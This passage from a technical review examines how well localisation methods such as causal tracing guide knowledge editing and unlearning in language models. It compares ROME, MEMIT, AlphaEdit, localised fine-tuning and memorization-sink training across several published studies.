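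Limiting the model's confidence hardly helped by itself, whereas early stopping did help with MEMIT. Either KL term almost restored the benchmark average, but only D_answer restored much of the locality. Preserving general ability and preserving individual facts can therefore depend on different restrictions. The KL terms compare predictions only on the editing prompts, so an editing method can sometimes protect mathematics or translation without including them in its sample text.

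Jeong and colleagues then extended the runs to 150,000 ZsRE facts. Locality fell to around 60% with KLOD, 30% with fine-tuning without the KL terms, and 10% with UltraEdit. UltraEdit's benchmark average fell substantially too, despite its lifelong normalisation.

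## Localised against unlocalised changes

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all edit MLP layers in the region that causal tracing linked to factual recall. This choice reduces collateral damage only if the same edit does more harm elsewhere, so a test must compare edits in both places. It must also control for the number of weights changed, because editing one matrix may do less harm than editing the whole model even if that matrix has no special connection to the fact.

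### Tracing a fact and editing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing identifies the best layer to edit for each fact. For each of 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already knew, they ran causal tracing on the MLP layers, restoring five adjacent layers at a time, and then used ROME to edit the fact separately at each of nine layers, from the first to the last. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

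Tracing was a poor guide to where edits work best. The tracing effect, measured by restoring a layer's activations, explained 1.6% of the variance in edit success. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). Tracing placed many facts well outside the usual editing region, some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

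The figure of 94.7% overstates the importance of the choice of layer. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance must come from failures there. Nearly every edit at the other layers succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Scores on reworded prompts are a fairer test because they varied more for reasons other than the layer. The layer explained 27.9% of the variance in these scores, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points.

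Hase and colleagues also repeated the test in settings where causal tracing might predict editing success better. They used MEMIT, two forms of constrained fine-tuning, and edits meant to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. One kind of edit matched the conditions of causal tracing by training the model to give the true answer when noise was added to the subject's name. Even for these edits, tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variance in success than the choice of layer alone. For 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, it explained 0.2 points more of the variance in ROME's success.

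Their neighbourhood scores bear more directly on collateral damage. These scores measure how little each edit changed the probability of the new answer on prompts about similar subjects. For ordinary ROME edits, the layer and the tracing effect together explained only 1.5% of the variance. Across all the methods and kinds of edit, tracing never added more than 2 percentage points to the variance explained. Tracing therefore barely helped predict which edits would leak onto neighbouring subjects, although the score misses leakage that changes the probabilities of other answers.

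The choice of layer did affect how much an edit damaged the model's knowledge of the edited subject. Before editing, the researchers had GPT-J write short texts beginning "[subject] is a", and afterwards they measured the edited model's perplexity on them. Edits to later layers generally raised perplexity less than edits to early layers, whereas the other scores were mostly better for edits to earlier layers. The best layer for writing a new fact may therefore be a poor choice for preserving what else the model knows about the subject.

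Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Because the layers' outputs add up in the residual stream, an edit at one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. Their results were similar on ZsRE and in GPT-2 XL, but they tested no model larger than GPT-J and used only short factual statements. The results show that causal tracing is of little use for choosing which layer to edit, though it may still be right about where information sits during recall.

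### What the fine-tuning baselines left out

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that editing researchers had been fine-tuning badly. For years, comparisons had seemed to support locate-then-edit methods because fine-tuning damaged the model and its edits didn't last. A common fine-tuning baseline, FT-L, trains the model on only the last token of the new answer. It also changes a layer chosen by causal tracing, so it isn't an unlocalised control, and when ROME beats it, the difference can't be attributed to localisation.

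Training order was a second handicap. Editing studies typically trained on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved to the next and never went back. Ordinary fine-tuning passes through the whole set several times. Yang and colleagues call the first procedure depth-first training (AAA, BBB, CCC for three facts) and the second breadth-first training (ABC, ABC, ABC).

They changed only the order in FT-M, which trains on the whole answer, and wrote 1,000 ZsRE facts into three models with one fact per update. The benchmark average covers MMLU, Natural Questions, sentiment classification, translation and GSM8K:

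| Model | Edit success, depth-first → breadth-first | Benchmark average, depth-first → breadth-first | Benchmark average, unedited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.3% → 99.7% | 28.3 → 39.3 | 57.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.1% → 100% | 18.1 → 15.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58.7% → 99.8% | 25.4 → 34.3 | 58.5 |

The new order fixed the forgetting of edits but left most of the damage to general capabilities, and in Mistral that damage grew slightly. Averaging the gradients from several facts in each update reduced the damage substantially, and benchmark scores rose as the batches got larger. A single fact's gradient can point in an erratic direction, and averaging cancels some of that variation.

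Yang and colleagues then compared locations directly by fine-tuning each of 160 places in Llama-3-8B separately: the whole layer, the attention block, the MLP block and two single MLP matrices, in each of 32 layers. They did the same in Mistral and Qwen. Almost all edits succeeded at nearly every location, which agrees with Hase and colleagues' results for ROME. General ability survived best when they changed a single MLP matrix, and usually survived better when they edited later layers. Edits to early layers had the highest success on reworded questions.

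This comparison is much stronger than one with a single random layer, because it covers nearly all the single-layer alternatives and edit success was about equal among them. It favours restricting the edit, but gives little support to the layers that locate-then-edit methods use, since the researchers chose the MLP output matrix of layer 22 for Llama, the whole of layer 23 for Mistral, and the output matrix of layer 6 for Qwen. Assuming that later layers are safer is therefore only a reasonable default.

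The Llama matrix contains about 0.7% of the model's weights, so the method, LocFT-BF, is still a narrow intervention. The researchers also tried fine-tuning several layers or the whole model, but dropped both approaches because these performed poorly and harmed general abilities.

### Fine-tuning at scale

In the main comparison, Yang and colleagues wrote 3,000 facts into each model and had it generate answers freely. These are the results on ZsRE, with edit success in per cent followed by the benchmark average:

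| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | – / 57.3 | – / 44.8 | – / 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 / 25.7 | 24.3 / 18.1 | 39.6 / 47.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 / 54.7 | 3.3 / 15.1 | 2.7 / 16.3 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 / 57.4 | 26.1 / 21.3 | 54.6 / 60.7 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 / 55.9 | 40.4 / 44.2 | 40.1 / 59.3 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 / 57.0 | 98.9 / 42.7 | 98.9 / 59.1 |

Other methods sometimes preserved the benchmark average better than LocFT-BF, but none came close to its edit success while keeping general ability in all three models. With 100,000 ZsRE facts, LocFT-BF still wrote nearly all of them and preserved the benchmark average in Llama and Qwen, whereas RLEdit and UltraEdit declined sharply after 20,000. In the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 100,000 edits lowered the average only from 64.8 to 62.5. The researchers couldn't search every layer of a model that large,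 so they based the edit location on the one they had found in the 7-billion-parameter version.

The comparison isn't quite equal, because LocFT-BF can return to every fact during training, while a sequential editor normally processes each batch only once. To add facts later, Yang and colleagues propose training again on the accumulated set, or collecting new facts into small batches first. They also chose the locations using GSM8K, MMLU and translation, three of the five benchmarks in the final average. This may raise LocFT-BF's scores slightly, but it can't explain the gap between them and MEMIT's.

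Its edits don't always carry over to new wordings, either. On CounterFact, where the reworded prompts begin with irrelevant text, only 11.8% succeeded in Qwen, compared with 40.9% for MEMIT. The damage could therefore be low partly because the edits apply to very few prompts. Training on more varied wordings made the edits carry over considerably better.

*Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) reported competitive results for ordinary training before *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* did. It found that, with two small modifications, standard fine-tuning matched or outperformed specialised editors at writing many facts. FT-L is nevertheless still used as a baseline, as in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026), which compares editors after a long run of single edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model edited with FT-L scored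 24.8% on Winogrande, a test with two options per question. Guessing would give about 50%, so either the model was badly broken or the scoring failed.

The same experiment shows that editing in the traced region didn't protect the model by itself. GLIME, the method it introduces, uses gradient descent to train MLP layers 4 to 8, the region that MEMIT and AlphaEdit also edit. It rehearses some earlier edits, trains on examples of good and bad answers to unrelated prompts, and makes new weight changes perpendicular to directions that mattered for earlier ones. On ARC, a science exam, the unedited model scored 80.2%. It scored 24.4% after editing with MEMIT, and 77.2% with either AlphaEdit or GLIME. The form of the update therefore made most of the difference.

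In a comparison with full fine-tuning, confining changes to traced layers similarly gave almost no protection over a long run of edits. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, wrote ZsRE facts into a model one after another. Locality ended at 1.6% when they fine-tuned every weight, 3.5% with ROME and 3.2% with MEMIT, but 37.9% with AlphaEdit. Because the first three scores are so close to zero, the small gap between full fine-tuning and ROME or MEMIT is weak evidence about which is safer.

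### Removing stories and random strings

Fine-tuning can add a fact almost anywhere in a model, whereas ablation can only remove what a component already does. The choice of component should therefore matter more for unlearning, which means removing something a trained model has learned.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained small language models on 20,000 children's stories once each and on another 100 stories 128 times each, often enough for the models to memorise them. In a second version of the training set, each repeated story came with a string of random tokens. The researchers used two localisation methods, one based on pruning and one on integrated gradients (the approach behind knowledge neurons), to find the neurons responsible for the repeated text. They removed those neurons and measured the loss on the repeated text and on new stories.

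Both methods damaged the model more when the memorised text was ordinary stories than when it was random strings. Integrated gradients removed the random strings with little damage but often failed to remove the stories. It also generally did less damage than pruning, so the choice of neurons affected how much damage unlearning caused. On the stories, it may have done less damage partly because it removed less of the memorised text.

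A likely reason is that a story shares its grammar, vocabulary and typical events with other stories. A model can memorise it by reusing what it has learned from them, which it can't do with a random string. Ghosal and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified linear network, in which gradient descent doesn't reach the solution that would store the memorised example separately.

Maini and colleagues found a similar contrast in an ordinary image classifier, trained on a dataset in which 10% of the images had wrong labels. Like a random string, a wrong label doesn't follow from anything else in the training data. They zeroed neurons (whole channels, in the convolutional layers) until the model's prediction for one image changed. On average, they had to zero 5.1 neurons for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Accuracy on the remaining training images was also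 about 10% higher when the target image was mislabelled. Zeroing fewer neurons would explain some of that difference, but the fact that fewer were needed is also a sign that the model stored the wrong labels more separately.

### Neurons reserved during training

Ordinary training may mix memorised text with general ability, so Ghosal and colleagues first tried to keep the two strictly separate from the start. They let repeated stories change only one group of neurons, and all other text change only the rest. The resulting model was worse even before they removed any neurons, because most neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Removing the neurons reserved for those stories made it worse still, and the extra loss grew as training went on.

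The reserved neurons stored the memorised text, as intended, but they were also active on everything else. Suppose the right output for some ordinary text is 10 and the reserved neurons contribute 2. The other neurons learn to contribute 8, so removing the reserved neurons lowers the output to 8, even though no memorised content was involved. A researcher can therefore know exactly which components learned a text and still damage the model by deleting them.

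The method in *Memorization Sinks* avoids this by switching off most of the reserved neurons during training. In the main experiment, 70% of the MLP neurons were always active, and each text also activated a fixed 30% of the remaining neurons, chosen by an identifier for that text. A repeated story therefore activated the same neurons each time. Those neurons were off for many other texts, so training on those texts couldn't overwrite what the neurons had learned. The always-active neurons were trained alongside constantly changing sets of reserved neurons, which kept them from depending on any particular one.

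After training, the researchers removed all the reserved neurons. Loss on new stories was about the same as in a normally trained model. Loss on the repeated stories rose from almost zero to about 66% of its value in a model that hadn't memorised them, so some memorisation remained. The method still gave a better trade-off between forgetting and damage than either way of searching a finished model. The edited model also outperformed one trained without the repeated stories, which means the shared neurons had learned something general from the repetition.

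Ghosal and colleagues repeated this in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on general web text. Removing the reserved neurons closed at least half of the gap in loss between memorised and new stories. Loss on new text was similar to or lower than in models trained without repeats. The training runs were small, at 1 to 2 billion tokens. The method also needs every copy of a text to have the same label. In the smaller tests, it tolerated errors in 10% of the labels but isolated memorised text much less well at 50%.

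The technique builds on example-tied dropout, in which Maini and colleagues reserved neurons for individual images. Their comparisons show that the reserved neurons mattered, not just the smaller number of active ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, networks with ordinary dropout or with a similar share of their weights removed still learned at least 99.5% of the wrong labels. When the researchers removed the reserved neurons, 3% of the wrong labels remained.

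The removal also cut accuracy on correctly labelled training images from 99.9% to 90.8%. Most of the images the model now got wrong were unusual or ambiguous, and some were in fact mislabelled. Accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. This is a good trade-off for classifying new photographs, but it would be a worse one for a language model if the unusual examples were rare facts that someone wanted to keep.

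### Rewriting compared with removal

The case for localisation is much stronger for removal than for rewriting. Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons and the mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B both affected their targets far more than the comparison components did. A poorly chosen ablation would have to remove many more components to have the same effect, and each of them might have another function. The search in *Memorization Sinks* succeeded on random strings, which shows how well localisation can work when the target really is separate.

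An edit can also succeed by leaving the old fact in place and adding a signal that overrides it. This may be why tracing didn't help Hase and colleagues even with edits meant to erase a fact, where it explained at most 0.3 points more of the variance in success than the layer alone. Those edits made the true answer less probable, which doesn't require deleting the weights that produce it. Someone who needs the information gone, for instance to protect a person's privacy, can't treat suppressing it as equivalent to deleting it.

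The best evidence against localisation is that Yang and colleagues could write facts almost anywhere in a model and found a safer place by trying the alternatives. Location still matters, because HiEdit, which uses a trained network to choose layers, preserved unrelated answers much better than RLEdit did with random layers. But that network learned from the results of edits, so its success supports choosing layers by their measured effects and doesn't show that the model stores the facts in those layers.

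Localisation might still reduce the damage from rewriting facts if a better method than causal tracing could predict the layer where editing each fact does the least harm. To show this, researchers would need to compare edits at the predicted layer, at random layers and at the layer that works best on average. The edits would have to succeed equally often on reworded questions, and the edited models would have to take the same tests of general ability. A method that only matched the best average layer would add nothing, since researchers can find that layer once and use it for every fact.
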